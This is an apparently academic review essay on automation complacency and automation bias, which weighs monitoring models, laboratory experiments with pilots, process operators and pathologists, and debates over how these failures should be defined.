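The sampling theorem from communications engineering is a starting point for finding the optimum. If a signal contains no fluctuation faster than W cycles per second, readings taken at slightly more than 2W per second are enough, in principle, to reconstruct it. Suppose an oil pressure gauge can swing up and down at most once every 20 seconds. W is then 0.05, and an operator needs a reading about every 10 seconds. A fuel temperature gauge that swings at most once every two minutes needs a reading only about once a minute. An operator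 who reads both gauges every 20 seconds is complacent about the oil pressure and sceptical about the fuel temperature.

If a warning light next to the oil gauge comes on for four seconds, an operator who looks every 10 seconds, as the theorem prescribes for the gauge, has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it. An investigator who knows only that the operator missed the light may call them complacent, even though their routine was perfect. An operator who looks every 40 seconds has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the light, but if they happen to see it, the same investigator will probably praise their vigilance.

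The theorem has a serious limitation as a standard for monitoring automation. While an automated system works, it may hold the gauges almost still, and the theorem then requires very little sampling. But people monitor the system because it might stop working, so the standard also has to reflect how often the system fails, how much harm a late response does, and how much time and attention each check takes.

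A simple model shows how these are related. Let c be the loss from each look, which takes attention from other work, and let d be the loss for every second a fault goes unnoticed. Faults occur at an average rate of λ per second. If the operator looks every T seconds, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, so the total loss per second is c/T + λdT/2. The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, and the total is lowest when T = √(2c/λd).

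Suppose faults occur once an hour and each second of delay in noticing one is twice as bad as having to take one look. The best interval between looks is then 60 seconds.

| Interval between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected cost of delay, per hour | Total | Moray and Inagaki's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 120 | 30 | 150 | Sceptical |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 60 | 120 | Eutactic |
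| 120 seconds | 30 | 120 | 150 | Complacent |

If the manufacturer improves the system so that it fails only once every four hours, the best interval doubles to 120 seconds. The operator in the bottom row is now eutactic without changing how often they check. So people who check a reliable system less may be responding sensibly to its reliability.

The 82 per cent detection rate in the 1993 experiment shows that people could catch many more failures while doing the same three tasks. But nobody had told participants how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a badly tracked target, so the result does not show that catching more failures was worth the attention it took.

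Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle such questions in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The best sampling strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, contrary to what the simple model above implies. The standard evidently depends heavily on what the modeller includes.

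They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with the view that complacency caused the poor monitoring. If participants were growing complacent as they got used to the automation, one would expect their monitoring to move further from the optimum.

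This is a problem for the usual interpretation of the 1993 result, in which detection got worse after twenty minutes. But the strength of the objection depends on the cost function used. With a different estimate of how harmful a missed failure is, the same sequence of glances could look like increasing neglect.

### Comparing checks made with checks needed

One way around the problem is to choose a task where the necessary checks are easier to specify. If an automated aid indicates that a valve is blocked, an engineer can list the readings that would confirm or rule out that diagnosis, whereas it is hard to calculate how often someone should glance at a gauge just in case.

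Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this idea with 24 participants who ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They compared the information participants looked up with the information needed to verify each diagnosis, and found that participants checked too little. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it, and these participants had tended to check less. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more thoroughly than those who had only received warnings about them.

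*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment that shows in more detail how this works. The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following the procedure. Each supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within their limits. When a fault occurred, a diagnostic aid sounded an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and suggested what to do.

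The simulation showed tank levels, flow rates and other readings for ten seconds at a time, and only when the participant clicked on them, so the computer could record every check. Participants also had to write down a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times, so checking competed with other work.

Bahner and colleagues measured complacency towards the aid's two functions separately. For diagnoses, they calculated the proportion of the relevant readings that a participant looked at before ordering a repair, with 1 meaning complete verification. For alarms, they counted clicks per minute in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid was indicating that all was well.

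During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other, but the experimenters warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The main test then lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

On average, participants looked at 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. For the last fault, 74 per cent of participants ordered the wrong repair. Those participants had checked 49 per cent of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 89 per cent for those who caught the mistake.

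The researchers measured checking while the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, so they did not have to infer complacency from the later error itself. Checking was related to who later went wrong, but the relation was far from perfect. A fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it.

A much higher proportion of participants followed the wrong diagnosis than in the other experiment. This may be partly because some participants in the other experiment had already seen wrong diagnoses in training, while nobody in this one had. But training is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the other experiment's two training groups were equal in size, then even if everyone who erred came from the group that hadn't seen wrong diagnoses in training, only about 42 per cent of that group would have erred.

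The results for alarms are harder to interpret. Participants who had experienced missed faults made 19 clicks a minute, and the others made 14. At the first missed fault in the test, 80 per cent of those without the experience failed to respond in time, compared with 18 per cent of those with it. At the second missed fault, the two groups did about equally well. The inexperienced group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from a warning.

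However, there is no standard for the right number of clicks, so 14 may have been too few, or it may have been about right and 19 too many. Participants who missed the first unreported fault also did not differ significantly from those who caught it on either measure of complacency. The experiment therefore does not show that the people who checked less were the ones who missed faults, though with so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

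Experience with missed alarms also made no difference to how thoroughly people checked diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more but not to check more between alarms. People can thus be complacent about one function of an aid and not another, much as trust can vary between functions in Lee and See's account of functional specificity. Training people out of complacency may require exposing them to each kind of failure.

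*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, compared people who had worked with an automated aid for different lengths of time before it failed. It also compared people experiencing their first failure with people experiencing their second. Failures had stronger effects than periods of faultless operation. For a similar reason, Wickens recommends letting people experience a failure in training, so that they don't see one for the first time at work.

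These experiments partly answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. Instead of counting missed failures, they compare the checks participants made with the checks that were necessary, as Moray and Inagaki called for. But "necessary" here means necessary to be certain that a diagnosis is right, which ignores the time that checking takes from other tasks. After nine correct diagnoses, a participant who had two other tasks to do and looked at 60 per cent of the readings might have been dividing their time quite well.

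A good reply for this experiment is that the instructions told participants to cross-check the aid. A standard can come from a duty as well as from a calculation. An airline may require pilots to confirm every change to the autopilot's settings, even if doing so is a waste of time on most flights. If the airline had good reasons for the rule, a pilot who skips the confirmation falls short of a justified standard. When an employer sets no rule, or sets one that nobody could follow while doing the rest of the job, we again have to ask how much checking is optimal.

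### Is complacency a folk model?

A more radical criticism is that complacency explains nothing at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, by which they mean a commonsense explanation that researchers have adopted as though it were science. They make three charges:

1. It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large concept down into things that people can measure.
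2. It is immune to falsification.
3. People easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

The first criticism fits the early definitions well. If an investigator attributes a missed altitude warning to complacency, and defines complacency as self-satisfaction, the investigator still hasn't explained why the warning was missed. SKYbrary's entry makes the same point, that nobody has described a mechanism that produces self-satisfaction and then turns it into a lack of vigilance.

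Railway safety offers an example of the third. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and classified 75 per cent of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In 2015, a team near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back along a line that was open to trains. They had already done so once that day without trouble and assumed it would be safe again. They agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. Nobody was monitoring an automated system, and the useful part of the explanation is the team's assumption, which can be described without the word "complacency".

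Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on performance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure concepts of this kind through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence can disprove claims about them. But they set out to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust, not complacency. Even a successful defence of those three would not show that complacency is an equally sound concept, because researchers can measure how much people trust an autopilot without knowing whether they check it enough.

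The experiments are a better answer to the charge that complacency cannot be falsified. If people in the 1993 study had missed just as many failures when they had only the gauges to watch, that would have been strong evidence against the idea that complacency depends on competing tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson claimed to have found data that did not fit complacency. They may be wrong, but they could not have made that argument if the concept were compatible with every possible observation.

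The lack of a mechanism was a fair complaint, and researchers outside the dispute had made it too. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, by Farrell and Lewandowsky, begins by acknowledging that much was known about when complacency occurs but that there was no strong psychological theory of it. To supply one, they built a computer model of how people perform under automation. Such a theory has to explain, among other facts, why monitoring holds up better if the automation hands control back to the person from time to time. Their article uses "complacency" only as a name for a decline in monitoring performance. In that sense, complacency is something to explain, so the charge that it fails as an explanation no longer applies.

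Dekker renewed his criticism in 2015 with *The danger of losing situation awareness*, which challenges the model in Parasuraman and Manzey's review that connects complacency with biased attention and loss of situation awareness. Dekker repeats an earlier warning from the engineering psychologist John Flach that such models are circular: people lose situation awareness because they are complacent, and the loss is then taken as proof of their complacency.

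This is a good objection when the missed signal is the only evidence of complacency. It does not apply to the spacecraft experiment, where the researchers had recorded each participant's checks before the aid's diagnosis went wrong. If the careful checkers had followed the wrong diagnosis as often as the careless ones, the researchers would have had to conclude that complacency, as they measured it, did not lead to the error.

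Accident investigators know that someone missed a warning, but they seldom have a record of how often that person checked the instruments over the preceding hour, or an agreed figure for how often they should have. Moray and Inagaki argued that, without this evidence, calling the behaviour complacent is a way to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be in the design of the system. In the Everglades crash, for example, one could ask why the autopilot could stop holding altitude without making this obvious to a crew busy with something else.

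Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, suggested that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether the person recognised the risk and, if so, whether they chose to accept it. The distinction is useful in practice because better information can help someone who did not recognise the risk, but not someone who understood it and went ahead. The track workers near Doncaster seem not to have recognised the risk.

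But her questions leave out a third possibility, which the laboratory experiments suggest is common. A person may know that a system can fail, and not want to take the risk, but still stop checking it because other tasks take up all their attention. The students in the spacecraft simulation had heard a direct warning that the aid could fail, so those who skipped the checks probably recognised the risk, and there is no sign that they deliberately accepted it.

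## Automation bias: letting the system's output replace one's own judgement

People can be complacent about an autopilot that gives them no advice, but automation bias requires something to follow, such as a diagnosis or an instruction, or at least a silence that a person takes to mean that all is well. Automation bias is a way of reaching a decision, so identifying it requires knowing not only how often someone checked the system but also what part its output played in their decision.

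### What the definition requires

In Mosier and Skitka's original 1996 account, as summarised by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, people who have an automated aid may decide without thoroughly analysing the available information because the aid's advice strongly biases them. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) applied the term to omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort, such as turning wherever the navigation system indicates.

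Taken literally, the 1998 definition equates automation bias with the errors it leads to, which occur only when the system is wrong. The bias is better defined as letting the system's output replace one's own judgement, with the errors treated as evidence of it.

Most accounts also require that evidence against the system's output was available. For example, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe people who favour automated recommendations over their own judgement even when they could have consulted contradictory and more accurate information. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, regard such evidence as part of the concept. A pilot who follows an automated navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing in the cockpit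 does.

One reason for the requirement is that a system's output cannot replace other information if there is none. A driver who follows the navigation system the wrong way into a one-way street, in fog too thick to read the sign, has made a mistake but has not ignored other information in favour of the system. The requirement also has a practical purpose, because when every source agrees, people who check everything and people who check nothing reach the same decision, and an experimenter cannot tell them apart by their answers.

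A system's output can also replace information that agrees with it. If a driver turns on the system's instruction without looking for a one-way sign, the instruction has replaced looking, even if the street is not one-way. Automation bias therefore requires other information to be available, but that information needs to contradict the system only when researchers have no evidence besides people's decisions. Bahner and colleagues recorded which readings people opened, so they could observe the substitution while the aid was still right.

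Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise appropriate to the role could, with their best mental effort, recognise that it contradicts the system. Evidence is not accessible if poor design or too much work makes consulting it unreasonably difficult. They discuss Lavender, an AI system that Israeli forces used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved some targets after only a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts did not have enough time to verify the output, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias.

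This condition prevents investigators from blaming operators for ignoring evidence that they had no time to consult. It also means that errors no longer count as automation bias once the workload becomes unreasonable, even though a higher workload is supposed to make automation bias more likely. It is not clear at what point a workload becomes unreasonable.

### The early experiments

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied how pilots shut down an engine in a flight simulation using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. Jovchevski and colleagues report that an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With the paper checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. Since some pilots made the mistake without automated advice,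 the electronic checklist can account for at most the difference of 50 percentage points.

The researchers concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its own indication of the aircraft's state. They concluded the same about crews who carry out the steps from memory, which is not a form of automation, so some of the danger may come from any routine that lets people act without looking at the instruments.

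In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with "glass" cockpits, which have computer displays in place of most dials. The pilots made omission errors on 55 per cent of the occasions when the automation failed to report a problem, and every pilot acted on a false warning of an engine fire. Jovchevski and colleagues say that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, but they also cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when reading mammograms. The wrong advice made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate.

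All the pilots acted on the fire warning, but this does not by itself show that the warning had replaced their judgement. Fire is a special case because a pilot who ignores a genuine warning may lose the aircraft, while one who needlessly shuts down an engine can usually still land with the other. Acting on the warning could therefore be sensible even for a pilot who doubts it.

Skitka and the same group had so far assumed that automation makes people less vigilant. They tested this in an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999. Half of the students performed the joystick, map and gauge tasks with an automated aid, and half without. Over eight trials, 100 events called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive six other times. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were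 always right.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for those without it. Since both groups had the same events and other tasks, the difference is good evidence that the automation caused the omissions.

Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, or 65 per cent. This is the average share of wrong directives followed, which is easily mistaken for the share of participants who followed them. Only one participant made no such commission errors, and 23 per cent made all six.

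The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) still treated the findings as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that it handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the events, because a few more position reports on time would not make up for shutting down a sound engine.

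Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to omission or commission errors in Skitka's next experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped to watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Across both conditions, crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The multiplication may have distracted the co-pilots too much for them to help, but real co-pilots have other work too.

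### How people come to follow wrong advice

A count of commission errors does not distinguish between the different ways of making them. The driver who turns into a one-way street on the navigation system's instruction may never look at the sign, may see it without taking in its meaning, or may read and understand it but decide that the navigation system must be right. The driver considers the evidence and gives it too little weight only in the last case.

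To test whether people discount evidence that contradicts an automated system, Skitka made sure that participants had such evidence. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer indicated a fire in engine 1 while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time after reading how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the stated reliabilities were balanced, someone with no preference for either source would average zero. The students averaged 0.01, and similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

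Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they check them and discount what they find. The scenarios only partly support this. An average score of zero can hide opposite preferences, and in the aircraft scenario the students' scores formed two clusters, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges. The students were also told each source's reliability as a percentage. Pilots have to judge an instrument's reliability themselves, and they may discount other sources when they do.

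The scenarios suggested another possible cause of commission errors. In the car and power plant versions, one source called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow whichever source called for action, especially when acting was safe or when doing nothing might be disastrous. In the earlier laboratory experiments, the aid had always recommended an action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something else. Some participants may therefore have followed the aid because they preferred acting to waiting, and would have followed the gauges just as readily if those had called for action.

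Manzey and colleagues used the same kind of spacecraft simulation as Bahner and colleagues to look more closely at what people do with contrary evidence. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students had a diagnostic aid and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The fault was not unusually difficult, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

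Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one and still ordered the wrong repair. The computer also recorded how long participants spent on each reading. Participants who rejected the diagnosis slowed down when the readings did not fit it, while those who accepted it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, so they may not have noticed anything unusual.

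The aid came in three versions: one only gave a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the participant had agreed. The wrong diagnosis was followed by 43, 50 and 36 per cent of participants respectively, and these differences were not significant. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with a different result. Pilots flying with ice on the wings or tail performed worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid, and the effect was greater if the aid also recommended a response. Manzey's three groups all received the same kind of wrong diagnosis, which may be why the additional functions mattered less. The 14 people in each group may also have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

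To find out whether participants had taken in the readings, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also discuss in *Misuse of automation*. This time, they stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the participant had looked at and what it had shown.

Eleven participants accepted the aid's diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one had opened them all and knew they contradicted the aid, but could give no clear reason for following it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall the necessary readings, so the questions were not too hard for someone who had paid attention.

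Three of the four who had looked without taking in the evidence reported that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The flow would have been standard if the aid's diagnosis had been right. Perhaps they never registered the number and filled it in from the diagnosis, or perhaps they saw it and later misremembered it to fit. The questions came too late to distinguish these possibilities. In either case, the aid's output seems to have influenced what they believed they had found, as well as saving them the trouble of checking.

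One case in eleven suggests that people rarely discount evidence they have understood, but this task made discounting unlikely. The participants had trained for hours, and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis, so anyone who understood the readings had no good reason to accept it. Doctors reading an ambiguous image, by contrast, can see everything relevant and still reasonably wonder whether the computer's judgement is better than theirs. Discounting is probably more common in such cases, but it is also harder to show that it is a mistake.

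### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system's output, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to such evidence and follows the system anyway. They see weak bias as negligence that closely resembles complacency. In strong bias, the person defers to the system, treating its judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the system.

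Their example of weak bias is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with having no advice. The students had looked up less of the information that could have verified the advice. Manzey's first experiment suggests that the effort of checking also matters. Participants carried out 98 per cent of the necessary checks when a fault took only two readings to verify, but 91 per cent when they also had to intervene in the system to be sure.

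Automation bias can occur without competing tasks. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people who had only one thing to do, such as looking for cancer on an X-ray or interpreting a heart trace. This differs from the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues studied in 1993, when almost nobody missed a failure if they had only the gauges to watch. But a single task can still be demanding, and verifying a diagnosis may take more thought than noticing that a gauge is in the red.

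The distinction between weak and strong bias does not cover everyone in Manzey's second experiment.

| What the person did with the contrary evidence | Participants | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look at all of it | 6 | Weak |
| Looked at it without taking it in | 4 | Unclear |
| Took it in and still followed the aid | 1 | Strong |

The four in the middle row tried to verify the diagnosis, so they do not fit the description of weak bias as a failure to attempt verification. But they noticed no contradiction, so they did not defer to the aid over their own judgement either. It seems best to group them with the weak cases, since the evidence did not affect their decision. They are harder to call negligent, though, because they opened every reading that a conscientious operator would have.

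People sometimes follow a system against their own judgement without showing strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software for predicting reoffending was especially reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. A judge who reasons like this has not overestimated its reliability, and may have weighed the evidence well before choosing to follow the software to protect their career.

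### Testing strong bias on pathologists

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in pathology as a clear case of strong bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 trained experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an estimate from an AI system. For half the images in each session, they had only ten seconds.

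The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one kind of genetic test requires at least that proportion of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI's help, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7 per cent of the 560.

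The 7 per cent understates how often experts who were initially right changed their judgement to follow wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Even so, experts mostly kept their original judgements when the AI disagreed, whether or not it was right. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may not be the main bias in this kind of work.

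The researchers measured how far experts moved towards the AI by dividing the change in an expert's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. An expert who first said 40 per cent and settled on 30 after seeing an AI estimate of 20 would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the time limit and 0.55 with it. Time pressure did not make overturned judgements more common (there were 19 with the limit and 19 without), but those made under pressure were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points for those made without it.

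Jovchevski and colleagues take the 38 overturned judgements as instances of strong bias, because the experts had formed correct judgements and then deferred to the AI. The two-week gap makes this doubtful. An expert who saw an image again, now with the AI's estimate, may not have remembered the first judgement or formed a new one before looking at the advice. In that case the expert had no judgement to give up and might have accepted the estimate without much thought, which would be weak bias.

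Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of this kind vary a good deal between experts, and probably also from day to day for the same expert. If the true value is 30 per cent, someone might say 27 in the first session and 23 in the second for no particular reason, and this would count as an overturned judgement if the AI's estimate was also below 25. The experiment had no group who judged the images alone both times, so we cannot tell how many of the 38 would have happened without the AI. Chance probably does not explain all of them, since the wrong estimates were off by an average of 24 points, which is a lot for a borderline case.

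### Is it rational to give way when unsure?

A reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' article objected more generally that the pathology experiment did not control for how confident the experts were. If they were unsure of their own judgement and had found the AI helpful before, following it was rational and therefore not a bias. Strong bias would then exist only when someone follows the system despite being confident that it is wrong, and the reviewer doubted that this ever happens.

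*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later experiment with pathology experts, reports that they relied on the AI more under time pressure and when they were more confident in the decisions they made with its help. If people gave way mainly because they were unsure, as the objection holds, one would expect greater confidence to go with less reliance. But agreeing with the AI might be what made them confident. In the same experiment, professional experience and self-assurance seemed to reduce reliance, which fits the objection better.

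Jovchevski and colleagues reply, first, that people's self-confidence may affect how much they trust the system, but that it has no bearing on whether that trust is well calibrated.

This follows from the usual definition of calibration, but it does not answer the objection. Even someone who knows exactly how accurate a system is must also consider their own accuracy when deciding whether to follow it. Suppose a pathologist classifies 70 per cent of images correctly and an AI system classifies 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 34 per cent of the images, with the AI right about 27 per cent and the pathologist about 7 per cent. If the pathologist always deferred to the AI, their accuracy would rise from 70 to 90 per cent, but they would abandon a correct judgement in 7 per cent of cases. The experiment found the same rate, so we cannot conclude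 from the rate alone that anyone trusted the AI too much.

The corrections are more informative. The pathologist in this example would have almost four mistakes corrected for every correct judgement overturned, but the real experts had 29 mistakes corrected and 38 correct judgements overturned. That does not look like sensible deference to a superior system. However, a difference of nine could easily be due to chance, and the advice did bring the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

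The second part of the reply, an example, is more persuasive. A loan officer thinks that a small-business applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people who earn their living from short-term jobs, but defers to the system because it has generally been accurate. The officer's uncertainty does not excuse the decision, because the officer set aside a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues say we could call the decision biased if it proved incorrect. But the officer reasoned equally badly whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan.

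They also mention the US Army's Patriot missile system, which mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they too had reason for doubt, having noticed that some of its displays were wrong. This may be strong bias, but as with the pilots' fire warning, operators who believe they may be under attack might fire despite serious doubts, because of what would happen if the system were right.

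Jovchevski and colleagues find more direct support in a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants played a six-round game in which they decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices and forming their own assessment. In the fourth round, some received advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among participants who had judged the other player very likely not to cooperate, 6 per cent of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44 per cent of those who received AI-labelled advice to cooperate. Expert-labelled advice had no significant effect.

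This is closer to strong bias than anything in the pathology experiment, because participants had assessed the evidence shortly before they received the advice. It also suggests that the source of the advice mattered, not just its content. The figures do not show why people changed their minds. If they had no grounds for thinking that the AI had more information than they did, they gave up a judgement based on evidence because of a label, which is strong automation bias. If they assumed that the AI had analysed far more of the other player's behaviour than they had seen, following it may have been a reasonable guess.

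## What "active" and "passive" mean for each term

Someone who abandons a considered judgement because an AI disagrees seems to have acted, while an operator who stops looking at a gauge seems only to have failed to act. Some authors therefore call certain failures with automation active and others passive, but they disagree about which are which, largely because they use "active" in different senses.

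### Competing uses

Aroyo and colleagues give overtrust a more active meaning than complacency, which they treat as a lack of vigilance. Citing Itoh's paper on driver assistance systems, they write that a person who overtrusts is "actively assuming a greater capability" than the system has.

Itoh never calls overtrust active. He contrasts complacency, which he describes as a lack of vigilance, with risk compensation, an intentional change in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. For example, a driver who trusts adaptive cruise control very much may deliberately drive in a riskier way. His separate point about overtrust is that even a vigilant person can misunderstand what a system does.

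Risk compensation and overtrust can occur separately. A driver who knows exactly what the cruise control can do might still follow the car in front more closely because of it. Another might wrongly believe that it brakes for stopped cars but drive no differently. Aroyo and colleagues may have conflated Itoh's two points, or they may have meant only that overtrust involves an assumption.

Their own account does not fit the contrast very well either. They describe automation bias as thinking that technology is more capable than it is, which would make it as active as overtrust. They also say that people who overtrust a system either do not perceive its errors or do not adjust their trust afterwards, and both are failures to do something.

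Writing for practitioners often uses "active" and "passive" to separate automation bias from complacency instead. Victor Yocco's *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an article in the software design magazine UXmatters, calls complacency passive because the user does not check. It calls automation bias active because the user checks, finds a discrepancy and defers to the machine anyway. One participant in Yocco's research thought a price looked high but concluded that they might be wrong because the system seemed confident.

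Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) base this division on the type of fault. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, they studied how people respond when a decision aid fails for the first time after working correctly. They associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Experimenters can apply this distinction easily because they decide whether the aid gives wrong advice or none.

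In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency is active rather than passive, because people who monitor an automated system too little are moving their attention to other tasks.

Some authors use the terms for different failures. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines automation bias as blind reliance without active monitoring, and associates complacency with a general expectation that the technology will work. With those definitions, one could reasonably swap Yocco's labels. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* links complacency to the assumption that a system is more competent than it is, but Aroyo and colleagues use that assumption to distinguish overtrust from complacency.

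### Four senses of "active"

"Active" has at least four senses in these papers. In the belief sense, a person is active if they hold a positive view of what the system can do. In the attention sense, they are active if they turn their attention from the system to something else. In the act sense, they are active if they respond to the situation by doing something, such as shutting down an engine, rather than doing nothing. In the role sense, they are active if their job is to control a process rather than just watch it.

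| Is the person active? | Overtrust | Complacency | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief sense | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes in strong bias, not necessarily in weak bias |
| Attention sense | Not necessarily | Often | Sometimes in weak bias |
| Act sense | Does not apply | No as regards checking, but may go on to act | Yes in commission errors, no in omission errors |
| Role sense | Either | No as regards the automated function | Either |

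No two columns match, and no row has a plain yes for one failure and a plain no for the other two. Several entries also depend on the case.

### Beliefs that nobody has examined

Overtrust is by definition active in the belief sense, because it is an attitude about what a system can do. But "actively assuming" suggests that the person has thought about it, and many users have never considered their system's limits.

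In Itoh's study, one driver crashed into a stationary queue of vehicles. Every participant had braked in time for such a queue in two earlier drives at a lower speed. Nobody had told them that the cruise control ignored stopped vehicles, and they may never have found out because they had braked themselves.

One driver in that position might look at the queue and think, "The car will stop for that." Another might not be thinking about the system but, if asked the day before, would have said that it brakes for stopped cars. A third might never have considered whether it does and would have had no answer.

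A driver who expects the car to stop is making an assumption in the fullest sense. A driver who would have said the day before, if asked, that the car would stop also has that belief, just as most people believe a chair will hold them without thinking about it.

The driver who has never considered the question is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what they do next. If they see the queue, watch the gap close and leave the braking to the car, they are depending on it to brake. They seem to assume it will, even if they have never put this into words. If they fail to notice the queue, we can't tell from their behaviour what they expect the system to do with stopped cars. They don't know about a limit, but that isn't overtrust, since someone who has no idea whether the car will brake might brake early for that very reason.

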